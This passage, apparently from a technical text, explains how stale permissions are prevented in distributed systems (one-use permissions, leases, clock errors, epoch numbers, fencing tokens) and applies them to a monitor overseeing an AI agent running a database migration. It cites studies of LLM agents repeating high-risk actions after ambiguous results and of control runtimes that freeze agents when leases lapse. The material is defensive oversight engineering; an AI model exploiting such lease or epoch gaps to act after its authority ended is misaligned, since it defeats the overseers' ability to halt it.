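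In the migration, the company could reverse the roles and have the monitor send a progress counter to the agent. The monitor would increase the counter each time it finished testing the backup and include it in every heartbeat and every "clear". Suppose it tests once a minute, and its testing thread hangs after finishing test no. 421 at 14:03:00 while a separate thread keeps sending "clear, test no. 421". If the agent allows 2.5 test intervals without an increase, it stops at about 14:05:30, whereas with an ordinary heartbeat timeout it would keep going because messages are still arriving.

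In this adaptation, the monitor should increase the counter only after examining the backup itself, because a loop that keeps rereading an old status page also completes its steps. The agent still needs a timestamp or a challenge, because the progress counter is a sequence number for tests and would rise at the normal rate even if every heartbeat were ten minutes late. The draft's own heartbeat timeout has the same weakness, because it counts from when the last event arrived. Each event carries a timestamp, so a stricter server could also check each event's age.

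The agent also needs a rule for when the monitor stalls. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that if an agent watching other agents for signs of attack stalls or becomes unreachable, the response should be the same as if something had gone wrong with the agents it was watching, for example reducing those agents' permissions until somebody is watching them again. In the migration, the agent would treat a stalled monitor as a "hold".

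A challenge can sometimes include the thing the monitor observes. The monitor could write the agent's random number to the backup disk, read it back and include it in the answer. Unlike a stored result, this would show that the disk was accepting data after the agent asked. The monitor would still have to check separately that the backup was complete.

### Permissions that work only once

The "clear" in the migration is a *standing permission*. It covers any number of batches while it is in force, so a second copy adds nothing during that time. A *one-use permission* covers a single action, such as deleting the old customer table or making a payment. If the agent treats a second copy as a second permission, it can act twice. A freshness check cannot prevent this if the copy arrives a second later and nothing else has changed, because both copies are fresh.

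Crossing off each permission after use isn't enough either, because the system may issue a new one when the agent asks again. This happened in the tests described earlier from *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. In the paper's example, a user confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost, so the agent repeats its request. The system issues a second one-use token, and another $500 leaves the account.

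The second token is authentic, unaltered, recent, correctly ordered and unused, but the user's decision has been used twice. The paper calls this *semantic replay* and proposes CapLease, a system that records the decision itself.

CapLease identifies each authorisation by the exact action and the user's confirmation. The action includes the user, the operation, all its details and its target, and the record also states how many times the action may happen. If the agent asks again under the same confirmation, the system finds the existing record and grants nothing new. Each permitted use goes through three states:

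1. *Issued*. The system has recorded the permission, but nobody has started the action.
2. *Prepared*. A program has claimed the permission and is about to act. The database allows only one program to make this change, so two workers cannot both claim the same use.
3. *Committed*. The tool has returned a receipt for the action.

A crash after the second step is the difficult case, because nobody knows whether the money has moved. CapLease gives each use a fixed key and sends it to the payment service with the request. After a crash, it repeats the request with the same key. If the payment service records these keys and has already paid, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. Such a service is called *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

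If the payment service ignores the key, CapLease cannot guarantee a single payment. When the researchers tested such a service, it produced duplicate payments.

The record must also be durable, because a system that lost it in a crash could grant the permission again. The guarantee depends on nobody restoring the record to an earlier state. Restoring a server from a snapshot, as in the migration, would do that if the snapshot included CapLease's database.

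The tests of repeated requests combined 282 high-risk actions with three families of language models, three repetitions and four kinds of uncertain outcome, which were lost acknowledgements, timeouts, ambiguous results, and restarts or handovers to another agent. Agents repeated the action in 31% of runs after an ambiguous result and in 24% after a restart or handover. The repeat rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the three model families, so the behaviour doesn't seem peculiar to one developer's models.

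The researchers then compared several controls on 282 constructed workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, which check whether an agent has the authority to act, stopped most unauthorised first actions but let every repeated one through. SUDP blocked the reuse of a permission but always allowed a new one for the same decision. CapLease blocked both, and it produced no duplicate effects in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the program at different points, provided the receiving service was idempotent.

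A simpler design did equally well. It kept the same records on a central server and gave the agent only a reference to them. The protection therefore comes from the durable record, and a company could probably build this protection into an existing database without adopting CapLease's tokens.

The results come from CapLease's own developers, and they depend on correct descriptions of the tools. When the researchers wrongly labelled tools that change things as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 security cases ended in an unsafe action. CapLease also has to recognise a repeated action when it is worded differently. On a separate set of paired requests, rules written for each tool cut the share of repeated actions that CapLease missed from 13.9% to 0.9%.

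Refusing a repeated request can leave an agent stuck. In a test of 100 tasks under attack, agents safely completed 9 after a plain refusal, 37 when the refusal included structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan. An agent told only that a transfer was refused may keep trying, when it could move on to the next step if it knew the transfer had already happened.

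For the migration, the company could number every batch and have the database store that number in the same transaction as the changes. If the confirmation for batch 212 is lost and the agent resubmits the batch, the database finds the number, skips the changes and reports that the batch is complete. The agent can then retry without converting the same amounts twice. This check has to be in the database because, after a lost confirmation, the agent has no reliable record of whether the batch went through.

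## Leases: permissions that end by themselves

A *lease* is a permission that ends by itself at a stated time unless somebody renews it. The permissions in design C were leases, because the monitor wrote an expiry time into each "clear". A lease limits how long a stale permission can last, even if every later message is lost. The limit depends on when the countdown starts, how long the lease runs, and what happens to a batch that is half finished when the lease expires.

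### Leases on copies of files

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for workstations that share a file server. A workstation runs faster if it keeps copies of the files it uses, but a copy goes out of date when somebody changes the original. Asking the server before every use avoids this but takes time and adds network traffic. Under a lease, the server guarantees that it will not change the file for, say, 10 seconds without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can use its copy in the meantime. When somebody saves a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease runs out.

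The Andrew file system had already used both extremes. Its prototype checked with the server each time, which overloaded the server. In the later version, workstations used their copies until the server notified them of a change. If the server couldn't reach a workstation, it let the change go ahead, and the workstation might use the old file for up to ten minutes, until its next routine check, which is the same failure as a lost "hold" in design B.

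A file server can postpone a change until the leases have ended, so nobody uses an outdated copy. The monitor in the database migration cannot postpone a disk failure, so its leases only limit how long the agent continues after one. For changes the company plans itself, the monitor can provide the same guarantee as the file server. If an engineer wants to take the backup offline for maintenance, the monitor can stop renewing leases, wait until the last lease has ended and the last batch has finished, and only then signal the engineer to go ahead.

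The holder gets slightly less than the full lease. In words, Gray and Cheriton's formula is:

effective term = max(0, term granted − (network time + 2 × processing time) − clock allowance)

The processing time counts twice because both the sender and the receiver handle the message. Suppose the monitor grants 16 seconds, the message spends 0.3 seconds on the network and 0.1 seconds at each end, and the clocks may differ by 2 seconds. The agent can then use 16 − 0.5 − 2 = 13.5 seconds. A 2-second lease would leave the agent no usable time. Gray and Cheriton pointed out that such a lease is worse than no lease, because the server still has to wait for it to end before changing the file.

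Longer leases save traffic, but the added savings shrink quickly. In Gray and Cheriton's model, if nobody else shares the file, the fraction of checking messages that remains is 1 / (1 + *R* × effective term), where *R* is the number of reads per second. They measured 0.864 reads per second on a workstation that was recompiling software. At that rate, a 10-second lease cuts checking messages to about 10% of what they would be if the workstation checked every time, and a 30-second lease cuts them to about 4%. Checking every time accounted for only 30% of the server's traffic, so a 10-second lease brought the total load within 5% of the load under a lease that never expires. These numbers come from one workstation in the 1980s, but the savings should diminish in the same way for any program that uses the same permission repeatedly.

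Short leases make failures easier to recover from. If a workstation crashes, others wait only seconds to change the files it was using. If the server crashes and loses its record of the leases it granted, it can wait for the longest possible lease to run out and start again. *Relaxed logs and strict leases* (Khuong, 2024), a draft proposal for coordinating programs that share storage, relies on the same property. With leases of at most 10 seconds, a new lease server can start with an empty memory after a little over 10 seconds. On the Cambrian line, by contrast, a restart that erased the speed restrictions let trains run too fast, and waiting would not have helped.

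### When the countdown starts

The monitor can state the end of a lease as a clock time, such as 10:00:30, but this only works if its clock and the agent's roughly agree. It can instead state a duration, which the agent should count from when it sent its request for the lease. Counting from the message's arrival is unsafe, as the redelivered "clear" no. 41 showed.

Suppose the agent sends request no. 57 at 10:00:00, and the monitor grants 16 seconds in a reply with the same number. The lease then ends at these times:

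| When the reply arrives | Counted from the request | Counted from receipt |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 second | 10:00:16 | 10:00:17 |
| After 6 seconds | 10:00:16 | 10:00:22 |
| After 20 seconds | Already over | 10:00:36 |
| After 1 second, with a duplicate after 12 | 10:00:16 | 10:00:28 |

If the agent counts the lease from when it sent the request, a delayed reply shortens the lease, and a duplicate reply has no effect because request no. 57 has only one sending time. The agent must then remember when it sent each request. If it loses that record in a crash, it should ignore the reply and ask again.

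Experienced engineers have got this wrong. In 2012 Trencséni and two colleagues published PaxosLease, a protocol in which a group of servers grants one program sole control of something for a few seconds. Their pseudocode started the owner's countdown only when the first round of replies came in. In *PaxosLease Revisited*, Trencséni (2026) tested the protocol with a model checker, a program that tries every order of events in a small version of a system. With the late countdown and the original rules for the other servers, the checker found a sequence in which two programs had control at once.

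Two databases, Keyspace and ScalienDB, had used the late countdown for years. According to Trencséni, an unrelated 2-second retry timer happened to prevent most of these failures, but the checker still found a sequence in which the timer fired too late. Servers that only needed to know who was in control started the countdown when the message arrived. This was safe only if messages took no more than 500 milliseconds, and the documentation did not mention that limit. Trencséni, who had helped write both databases, found these faults by analysing the code and did not reproduce them in the running software.

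*LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) describes similar bugs in two widely used implementations of Raft, a method by which database servers agree on a leader. Message delays in HashiCorp's version and a miscalculated lease timeout in etcd's could each lead to outdated answers. Users had reported the first bug in 2016 and the second in 2024, and both were still open when Davis and colleagues wrote.

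Counting from receipt can be made safe with an extra step. *Bodega* (Hu, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2025) describes a standard method in which the two sides first exchange a pair of messages that opens a short time window. The holder accepts the first renewal only inside that window, so the grantor can work out the latest time the holder might have started counting. For a monitor and an agent, counting from the request is simpler.

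One system for supervising AI agents already does this. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, describes software for agents that launch simulations on high-performance computers. Each process in a job runs under a supervisor, which sends regular heartbeats signed with a hardware key. A group of coordinators grants a lease in answer to each valid heartbeat, and the supervisor calculates when it ends:

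expiry = time the heartbeat was sent + lease length − safety margin

The supervisor measures all of this on its own clock, which doesn't need to match the coordinators' clocks. Each heartbeat has a sequence number and can be used to obtain only one lease. When an attacker program replayed all 623 heartbeats on record, it renewed no leases.

The supervisor checks the lease every 100 milliseconds and freezes the process if the lease has run out. In one test with 6-second leases, Metere shut down two of the four coordinators, which left too few to grant renewals. All 16 processes stopped 3.23 seconds later, presumably sooner than 6 seconds because their leases had started counting before the shutdown and the margin shortened them further. They resumed 1.32 seconds after the coordinators restarted, and the job finished normally. Metere's company sells the hardware key. Every test ran on a single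 computer, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it works over a real network.

### The longest time an old permission can have effect

Leases put a ceiling on the harm that loss, delay and duplication can do. After the backup fails, three periods can pass one after another before the agent's last batch is finished:

- the time the monitor needs to detect the failure, *d*
- the length of a lease granted just before then, *L*
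- the time to finish a batch that the agent started just before the lease ended, *b*

The longest exposure is therefore *d* + *L* + *b*.

Suppose the company has improved its monitor so that it starts a test every 1.5 seconds and each test takes half a second. It then detects a failure within 2 seconds. Leases last 16 seconds, and a batch takes at most 10. In the worst case:

- At 10:00:00 the backup fails, immediately after the monitor has examined it.
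- Just before 10:00:02 the agent requests a lease, and the monitor grants it because the next test has not finished.
- Just before 10:00:18 the lease is about to end, and the agent starts a batch.
- Just before 10:00:28 the batch finishes.

The exposure is 2 + 16 + 10 = 28 seconds. No combination of lost, late or repeated messages can extend it, as long as the agent counts the lease from its request and checks it immediately before each batch. If the agent counted from receipt, the delivery delay would add to the exposure. The total could then exceed four minutes, even on a network that discards undelivered messages after four minutes, as Iridium's now does.

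With the original monitor, which tested once a minute, the exposure would be about 60 + 16 + 10 = 86 seconds. Halving the lease would save only 8 seconds, while testing more often could save nearly a minute.

Clocks that run at the wrong speed add little to the exposure. Suppose every clock may be up to 1% fast or slow, which would be very poor for a computer. A slow clock stretches both the monitor's testing interval and the agent's lease, so the exposure rises from 28 seconds to (2 + 16) / 0.99 + 10, or about 28.2 seconds. At a more typical error of 0.01%, the increase is less than 2 milliseconds.

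For planned maintenance, errors on both sides matter, because the monitor has to be sure the agent's lease is over. If the agent's clock is 1% slow, its 16-second lease really lasts 16.16 seconds. If the monitor's clock is 1% fast, it counts 16.32 seconds in that time. The monitor therefore has to wait at least 16.33 seconds after its last grant, plus the time for a final batch. Trencséni states this as a general rule, in which *ρ* is the largest error in clock speed:

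holder's lease × (1 + *ρ*) ≤ grantor's wait × (1 − *ρ*)

### How often a lease lapses by accident

Shorter leases reduce the exposure, but they also run out more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose the agent asks for a renewal every 5 seconds, and 1% of attempts fail because the request or the reply gets lost. Losses are independent, and a successful exchange takes just under 1 second.

The agent requests a 15-second lease at second 0 and asks again at seconds 5, 10 and 15. The reply to the last request arrives just before second 16, which is too late, so the lease lapses if the requests at seconds 5 and 10 both fail. There are 17,280 renewals a day, and the probability of a success followed by two failures is 0.99 × 0.01², so the lease lapses about 1.7 times a day.

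With a 16-second lease, the reply to the third request arrives just in time, and the lease lapses only if all three fail. That happens about once in 58 days. One extra second of exposure has made accidental lapses a hundred times rarer. A further four seconds would achieve nothing, because the next request doesn't go out until second 20:

| Lease | Renewal every | Failures in a row before it lapses | Accidental lapses | Longest exposure |
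|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 | 1.7 a day | 27 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 | One in 58 days | 28 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 3 | One in 58 days | 32 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2 seconds | 3 | One in 23 days | 19 seconds |

The last row suggests that a company can have both a short exposure and few lapses if it uses two and a half times as many messages.

This is too optimistic, because real losses come in bursts. Suppose the network loses messages only during one 20-second restart each day, for an overall loss rate of about 0.02%. If those losses were independent, a 16-second lease would lapse about once in 12,000 years. Instead it lapses every day, because the restart blocks four renewals in a row. An 8-second interruption would also make the 7-second lease lapse, but not the 16-second one. More frequent renewals help against scattered losses, but whether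 a lease survives an outage depends almost entirely on its length.

OpenShift, Red Hat's software for running programs on clusters of computers, uses much longer leases for this reason. Several copies of a management program may be running, but only the one with the lease may act. The Red Hat bug report *openshift-controller-manager and operator needs to handle API server downtime gracefully in SNO* recommends a lease of 137 seconds. The holder tries to renew it every 26 seconds and gives up after 107 seconds without success. These settings tolerate a 78-second outage of the central server and a 30-second clock difference. Another Red Hat bug report, *Set proper default lease configuration*, describes software that crashed often because its lease settings did not tolerate disruption. Red Hat fixed it by adopting the recommended durations.

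A lapse may do little harm. When a 15-second lease in the migration lapses after two failures, the next reply usually arrives within a second and the agent carries on. Nobody is likely to notice if the agent only waits before starting the next batch, but 1.7 lapses a day may be a nuisance if it undoes a batch and releases its locks each time. The company should therefore work out how much disruption a lapse causes before it lengthens the lease to avoid lapses.

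### What an explicit "hold" adds

With leases, the monitor can stop the agent by not renewing its lease. A "hold" is still worth sending because it usually stops the agent sooner. If the hold takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the agent starts no more batches after 2.3 seconds and finishes the current one by 12.3. If the monitor only stopped renewing, the agent would have between 10 and 16 seconds left on its lease and could start another batch just before it expired.

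The monitor can also answer the next renewal request with a refusal. If the first "hold" gets lost, the agent learns of the failure from the refusal about 5 seconds later. But if the channel is dead, neither message arrives and the exposure is still 28 seconds, so the "hold" shortens the exposure only in the usual case.

Red Hat reports a similar difference in OpenShift. A program's successor gets the lease within 26 seconds if the program releases it when shutting down, but may have to wait 2 minutes and 43 seconds if the program crashes first. A test that checked whether programs released their leases properly failed often, and in one run the successor waited 144 seconds. Kubernetes, the open-source system that OpenShift runs on, has an option to make one of its main programs release its lease when it exits, so that its successor can take over faster.

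For planned changes, if the agent confirms that it has stopped, the engineer can take the backup offline immediately instead of waiting for the lease to end. With many agents, waiting may be easier than collecting every reply. Gray and Cheriton suggested this for system files that every workstation used. The server would broadcast one renewal for all these files, leaving out any file that was about to change so that its lease would run out. The server wouldn't need to contact each workstation or keep a list of who held a lease.

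A message that ends a lease early can arrive late. Suppose the agent finishes a job, sends a message giving up lease no. 57, and later obtains lease no. 60. If the message arrives only then, and names the agent but not the lease, the monitor may treat the agent as idle and let the engineer disconnect the backup. In Trencséni's tests, a protocol with this flaw could put two programs in control at once. A message giving up a lease should therefore specify which lease it ends.

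A late grant can also undo a "hold". Suppose the agent requests a lease and the monitor grants it, but then the backup fails and the monitor sends a "hold" that arrives before the grant. The agent stops, then starts again when the grant arrives. To avoid this, the agent can record when the "hold" arrived and ignore replies to requests it sent before then. The monitor detected the failure before it sent the "hold", so if it grants a request that the agent sent after the "hold" arrived, the backup must have recovered.

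### Clocks that are wrong, set back or stopped

Only some clock errors are dangerous. Gray and Cheriton noted that if the holder's clock is slow, the holder may keep using a lease that has ended, and if the server's clock is fast, the server may change a file too early. The opposite errors only cause extra traffic, because the holder gives up its lease sooner than it has to. If the lease states a duration, only the speeds of the clocks matter, not the times they show.

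If a lease ends at a set clock time, the agent has to stop early by the largest possible difference between the clocks. This margin is getting smaller. Davis and colleagues report that Google's internal time service had an average error of 4 milliseconds in 2012, and that the Amazon servers they rented were off by less than 50 microseconds on average. Amazon also offers a program that calculates how wrong the local clock might be. An agent that uses such a service loses almost no time by stopping early, but it depends on the service being right.

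A larger danger is that somebody changes the clock. Suppose the agent's lease ends at 10:00:16, and at 10:00:10 an administrator sets the clock back by an hour. The agent now has an hour and six seconds left. Computers also have a *monotonic clock*, which counts elapsed time and can't be set back. Metere's supervisor uses one. Keyspace and ScalienDB used the ordinary clock for every lease, and Trencséni found that neither guarded against changes in both directions.

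On Linux, the usual monotonic clock stops while the computer is suspended. If somebody suspends an agent's virtual machine with 12 seconds left on the lease and wakes it an hour later, the agent may still find 12 seconds left. Lease software should use the Linux clock that includes suspended time. Even then, the agent could check its lease, freeze for a minute and then send the batch it had just approved. Trencséni lists this among the limits of his own protocol. The agent's clock cannot solve it, because the agent can't check the clock while frozen.

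Simple arithmetic mistakes can also extend a lease. In one of Trencséni's databases, the program checked that a lease was still valid, then read the clock again and subtracted to find the time left. If the lease expired between the two readings, the result should have been slightly negative. But the program used a type of number that cannot be negative, so the result wrapped round to a very large number and the program treated the expired lease as valid. Reading the clock once and using that value for both steps avoids this.

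### Renewals that no longer reflect a check

A lease protects the migration only if the monitor's renewals depend on the backup being healthy. Programmers usually automate renewal, so it can continue after the reason for it has gone. Gray and Cheriton mentioned a mild version of this problem, in which an idle workstation keeps renewing leases on files that nobody is using and so delays anyone who wants to change them.

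Davis and colleagues describe a more serious one, which they call a "faux leader". A database server's disk fails and it can no longer save anything, but the software that renews its lease still works, so the other servers cannot replace it and the whole database is stuck. In LeaseGuard, a server can renew its lease only by saving an entry to the database's log and copying it to most of the other servers, so a server that cannot do this loses its lease.

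The monitor can apply the same principle by measuring each lease from its latest good reading. It grants 16 seconds minus the age of that reading, so if the reading is 12 seconds old, the agent gets 4 seconds. The agent still counts from its request, which it sent before the monitor granted the lease, so the lease always ends within 16 seconds of the reading that justified it.

If the monitor's tests hang, the leases get shorter and shorter, and after 16 seconds there are none. The original monitor, which tested once a minute, could not have granted leases for most of each minute, so the company would have noticed at once that it was testing too rarely. Shorter website certificates come with limits on how old an ownership check can be, which serve the same purpose.

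This also removes the detection time from the exposure, because the lease now starts with a reading from before the failure. The longest exposure becomes 16 + 10 = 26 seconds. However, a 14-second lease survives one failed renewal but lapses after two in a row. For the lease to survive two, the company would have to measure 18 seconds from each reading, which brings the exposure back to 28 seconds. The reason to use this method is that it catches a monitor that has stopped testing.

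### Actions that last longer than the lease

The exposure of 28 seconds assumed that no batch takes more than 10 seconds, but some database operations take much longer. If the agent started a 40-minute table rebuild just before its lease ended, the rebuild could run for 40 minutes without a backup, and the lease would barely have limited the exposure.

Freezing the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has begun. Metere tested 16 language-model agents with 10-second leases and again shut down two coordinators. All the agents and the simulations they were running froze after 7.8 to 7.9 seconds. None of the agents sent a request to the language model during the 10.2 seconds they were all frozen, but one request sent earlier still went through. In the migration, the database would likewise finish a batch it had already received, even if the agent had since frozen.

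The usual remedy is to start an action only if it can finish in the time left on the lease. If a batch can take 10 seconds, the agent needs at least 10 seconds left on its lease before it begins. Every batch then ends before the lease does, and the longest exposure falls to *d* + *L*, or 18 seconds. The 40-minute rebuild could never start under a 16-second lease, so the company would have to split it into smaller steps or grant a longer lease for it.

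The rule makes the agent more sensitive to lost messages. With renewals every 5 seconds, a 16-second lease normally has at least 10 seconds left, which is just enough. After one failed renewal it has less, so the agent may have to wait up to 5 seconds before the next batch. That could happen about 170 times a day. The company would need a 26-second lease to avoid a pause after two failed renewals in a row, which would bring the exposure back to 2 + 26 = 28 seconds.

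Smaller batches are an improvement. If each takes at most 1 second, a 17-second lease tolerates two failed renewals in a row and still leaves time for a batch, and the exposure is only 19 seconds. Each batch has fixed overhead, so the migration may take longer overall, but an interruption also wastes less work.

The agent needs a reliable upper limit on how long a batch takes, because a batch that usually takes a second can take a minute if another program has locked the same records. Many databases accept a time limit with each command and undo the command if it takes too long, so the agent can set the limit slightly below the time left on its lease. But undoing the work also takes time, and a command delayed on its way to the database can still take effect after the lease has ended unless the database rejects it.

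## Epoch numbers: refusing everything issued before a change

To reject a command that arrives after its lease has ended, the database must be able to tell that the command's permission is out of date.

An *epoch number* is a counter that rises whenever authority or the governing conditions change, for example when a new monitor takes over. Each permission carries the current epoch number, as does each command the agent sends under it. Once a receiver has the new epoch number, it can refuse everything issued before the change.

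Epoch numbers are easy to confuse with sequence numbers and with *state versions*, which identify the condition that somebody checked:

| Counter | What it identifies | When it rises in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch number | A period of authority | A new monitor takes over, or the company changes the rules |
| Sequence number | One message from one sender | The monitor sends a message |
| State version | The condition that the monitor checked | The company makes a new backup |

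A "clear" could carry three numbers, such as epoch 8, message 41 and backup 93. When backup 94 replaces backup 93, the "clear" no longer describes the current backup, even though the epoch is still 8 and no newer message has arrived.

Chubby, a service that Google's programs use to coordinate, keeps separate counters for this reason. Burrows (2006) explains in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that every file in Chubby has one counter that rises when a program changes the file's contents and another that rises when a program takes the file's lock. The contents counter is a state version. A program can make a write conditional on that counter still having the value the program last read. The lock counter works as an epoch number.

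### The rule

The receiver remembers the highest epoch it has seen, *h*. When a message with epoch *e* arrives, it first verifies the signature and then compares the numbers:

- If *e* < *h*, it refuses the message and replies with *h*.
- If *e* = *h*, it goes on to its other checks.
- If *e* > *h*, it saves *e* to durable storage as the new *h* and then goes on to its other checks.

The receiver has to check a message's signature before trusting its epoch number. Otherwise an intruder could send a message with epoch 1,000,000, and the receiver would refuse every genuine message after it.

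The reply to an outdated message matters because the sender may not know that anything has changed. *Paxos vs Raft* (2020) describes this process in Raft, a method for choosing a leader among database servers. A leader that sends a message with an old number gets a refusal containing the current one. It then updates its number and stops acting as leader.

### A new message from an old monitor

Suppose the company has a spare monitor for its database migration. Monitor A is in charge and uses epoch 7.

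- At 14:00 monitor A freezes because of a fault in its virtual machine.
- At 14:05 the company puts monitor B in charge with epoch 8, and moves the backups to a new disk.
- At 14:06 monitor B finds that the first backup on the new disk is incomplete. It sends "hold", and the agent stops.
- At 14:10 monitor A wakes up. It tests the old disk, finds an intact backup there and sends "clear", stamped 14:10.

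The backup on the old disk is readable, but it does not include the latest customer orders. If the agent resumes and a batch goes wrong, the company cannot recover those orders.

Monitor A's "clear" passes every freshness check. Its signature is valid, it is only seconds old, and its sequence number is higher than that of any earlier message from monitor A. Monitor B numbers its messages separately, so the agent cannot compare the two sequences. Challenging monitor A with a random number would not help either, because the monitor would test the old disk again and return a prompt, correctly signed answer.

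The message and the reading it is based on are both recent, but monitor A is no longer in charge, and the agent can tell this only from the epoch number. The agent has already accepted epoch 8 from monitor B's "hold", so it refuses monitor A's message, which carries epoch 7, and replies with the current number. Monitor A then stops sending permissions.

The company could try to avoid the problem by switching off monitor A before starting monitor B, but it may be unable to reach A if A has frozen. It also cannot tell from silence alone whether A has stopped for good.

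### Kleppmann's paused client

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explained in 2016 why a lease needs this kind of number. He was criticising Redlock, an algorithm for leases built on the database Redis, but his argument applies to any lease. It concerns two programs, or *clients*, that want to change the same file in shared storage:

1. Client 1 obtains a lease with the number 33, reads the file and prepares a change.
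2. Client 1 pauses, and its lease runs out.
3. Client 2 obtains a lease with the number 34 and writes its own change. The storage records the number 34.
4. Client 1 resumes without noticing the pause, and sends its write with the number 33.
5. The storage has already processed a write numbered 34, so it rejects the late one.

Without the last step, client 1 would overwrite client 2's work. Kleppmann calls the number a *fencing token*. It increases each time a client obtains the lease, so it is an epoch number for permission to change the file.

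Checking the lease immediately before writing does not solve the problem, because client 1 can pause between the check and the write, and the lease can expire during the pause. Many programs pause occasionally for *garbage collection*, which reclaims memory they no longer need. These pauses are usually short, but some have lasted several minutes. A program can also stall while it waits for a disk or a busy processor, or because somebody has suspended it by mistake. HBase, a widely used database, once had this bug.

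Even a client that never pauses can cause the same damage, because the network can hold up its write. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets by about 90 seconds. With that delay, a write sent with 10 seconds left on the client's lease would have arrived about 80 seconds after the lease ended. No check by the client could have prevented this, because the lease was still valid when it sent the write.

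The check therefore belongs at the *point of effect*, where an action takes effect. In Kleppmann's example this is the storage, the only component that can compare the numbers at the moment the write would change the file.

Redlock cannot supply fencing tokens because it labels each lock with a random value, so the storage cannot determine which of two locks is newer. Redis's creator published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann acknowledged that it made some good points but stood by his conclusions. He did not claim that every lock needs fencing tokens. A simple lock that sometimes fails is good enough if it only prevents a program from occasionally sending the same email twice. The migration needs stronger protection because a late batch could destroy data.

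Readers can reproduce the failure with a demonstration from etcd, the database where Kubernetes stores its settings. The user starts client 1, revokes its lease, lets client 2 write and then resumes client 1. The storage program rejects client 1's write because its version number doesn't match the newer one.

Kleppmann's example leaves a small gap because the storage first receives the number 34 when client 2 writes. Suppose client 1's delayed write arrives after client 2 has read the file but before client 2 has written to it. The highest number the storage has received is still 33, so it accepts client 1's change, and client 2 then overwrites that change without having read it. A new leaseholder can close the gap by registering its number with the storage before reading anything.

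### Putting the check in the database

The agent in the migration has the same weakness as client 1, because it can freeze just after approving a batch and send it several minutes later.

To prevent this, the company could store the current epoch in a single-row table in the customer database. The agent attaches the epoch of its permission to each batch. The database compares the two numbers in the same transaction that rewrites the records, and locks the row until the transaction ends. Without that lock, somebody could raise the epoch after the comparison but before the database rewrites the records.

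When the backup fails, the monitor raises the epoch number in the table from 8 to 9. The database then refuses every batch from epoch 8, including one delayed in the network for 90 seconds. After the repair, the monitor issues a new permission under epoch 9.

The database then enforces the monitor's signals even if the agent never receives the "hold" or ignores it. A batch already in progress keeps the row locked, so the monitor has to wait for that batch to finish before the new number takes effect. This works only if the monitor can reach the database.

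For services that cannot compare epoch numbers, Chubby has a cruder measure called a *lock-delay*. If a program holding a lock crashes or loses contact, Chubby keeps the lock unavailable for a while so that the program's last requests can arrive before another program takes over. When Burrows wrote, the longest delay a program could choose was one minute, so a packet held up for 90 seconds could have arrived after another program had taken the lock. Burrows called the measure imperfect but useful against everyday delays and restarts.

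### One holder for each number

The epoch rule works only if no two monitors use the same number. If monitors A and B both had epoch 8, the agent could not tell which was in charge.

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes how Raft ensures that each epoch, which it calls a *term*, has at most one leader. A server that wants to become leader raises the term by one and asks the other servers for their votes. Each server votes at most once per term, and the winner needs a majority. Two candidates cannot both win the same term, because any two majorities share at least one server, and that server cannot have voted for both.

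Suppose the leader of term 7 freezes and the other servers elect a new leader for term 8. When the old leader resumes and sends instructions, the servers that have reached term 8 refuse them. Each entry in Raft's log also has a position number, so Raft uses both an epoch number and a sequence number.

The company can use the table in the customer database to hand out epochs instead of building its own version of Raft. A new monitor raises the number in a transaction and takes the result as its epoch. If two monitors try this at the same moment, the row's lock makes one wait for the other, so they get different numbers.

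In Chubby, the lock service hands out the number and other servers check it. A program with a lock can request a *sequencer*, a short piece of text containing the lock's name, the type of lock and its current number. The program sends the sequencer with each request to another server, such as a file server. The file server compares it with Chubby's current data or with the most recent sequencer it has received, and rejects the request if the sequencer is out of date. Burrows reported that adding a basic version of this protection to an existing system required one extra statement in the program to take the lock, one extra number sent with each write, and a single test in the file server.

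Chubby uses the same protection. When a server takes over as master, it chooses a new epoch number, which clients must include in every call. The new master therefore rejects old packets meant for its predecessor, even if both ran on the same machine.

### Receivers that have not heard of the change

A receiver can refuse a message from an old epoch only if it has received the new epoch number. If the network loses monitor B's "hold", the highest epoch number the agent has received is 7, so it accepts monitor A's "clear". An epoch number kept only at the agent therefore does not protect against a lost "hold".

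*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines this problem for agents that use several outside services. When they stop, these agents can leave behind queued messages, scheduled jobs or credentials they have passed to other agents. In one example, an agent reserves something with a provider and puts a message in a queue. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. A worker elsewhere then reads the message and turns the reservation into a real action.

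The protocol first retires the old epoch in a central ledger. Each outside service still accepts work from that epoch until it installs its own *fence*, a barrier against the old epoch. The protocol reports success only when every registered service has installed its fence and the system has accounted for all the work each service accepted before installing it. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and waiting longer never turns that into success.

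Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 simulated cases without real providers. A late action got through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the epoch centrally. The system rejected such actions in two runs that added fences, in one that involved a restart and in one with a stale process. These few runs illustrate the difference well but provide little evidence of how often late actions occur in practice.

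Leases protect a receiver that never receives the new epoch number. An ordinary lease on the agent's permission isn't enough, because monitor A could keep renewing it after waking up. Monitor A also needs a lease on its role as monitor, which it must check before granting anything. Chubby's master holds a similar lease for a few seconds at a time, during which the other servers won't elect a replacement.

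Suppose monitor A's lease on its role ends at 14:00:10, and the agent's leases last 16 seconds, counted from when the agent sends each request. Any request that monitor A grants must have reached it before 14:00:10, so the agent has to stop by 14:00:26, apart from a small allowance for clock errors. This is true even if monitor A freezes between checking its own lease and replying. The agent doesn't have to know that monitor B exists.

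The two defences cover different failures. A lease stops an agent that has lost contact with the current monitor, and an epoch check at the database stops commands that were issued before the change but arrive after it, however long they were in transit.

### Forgotten and repeated numbers

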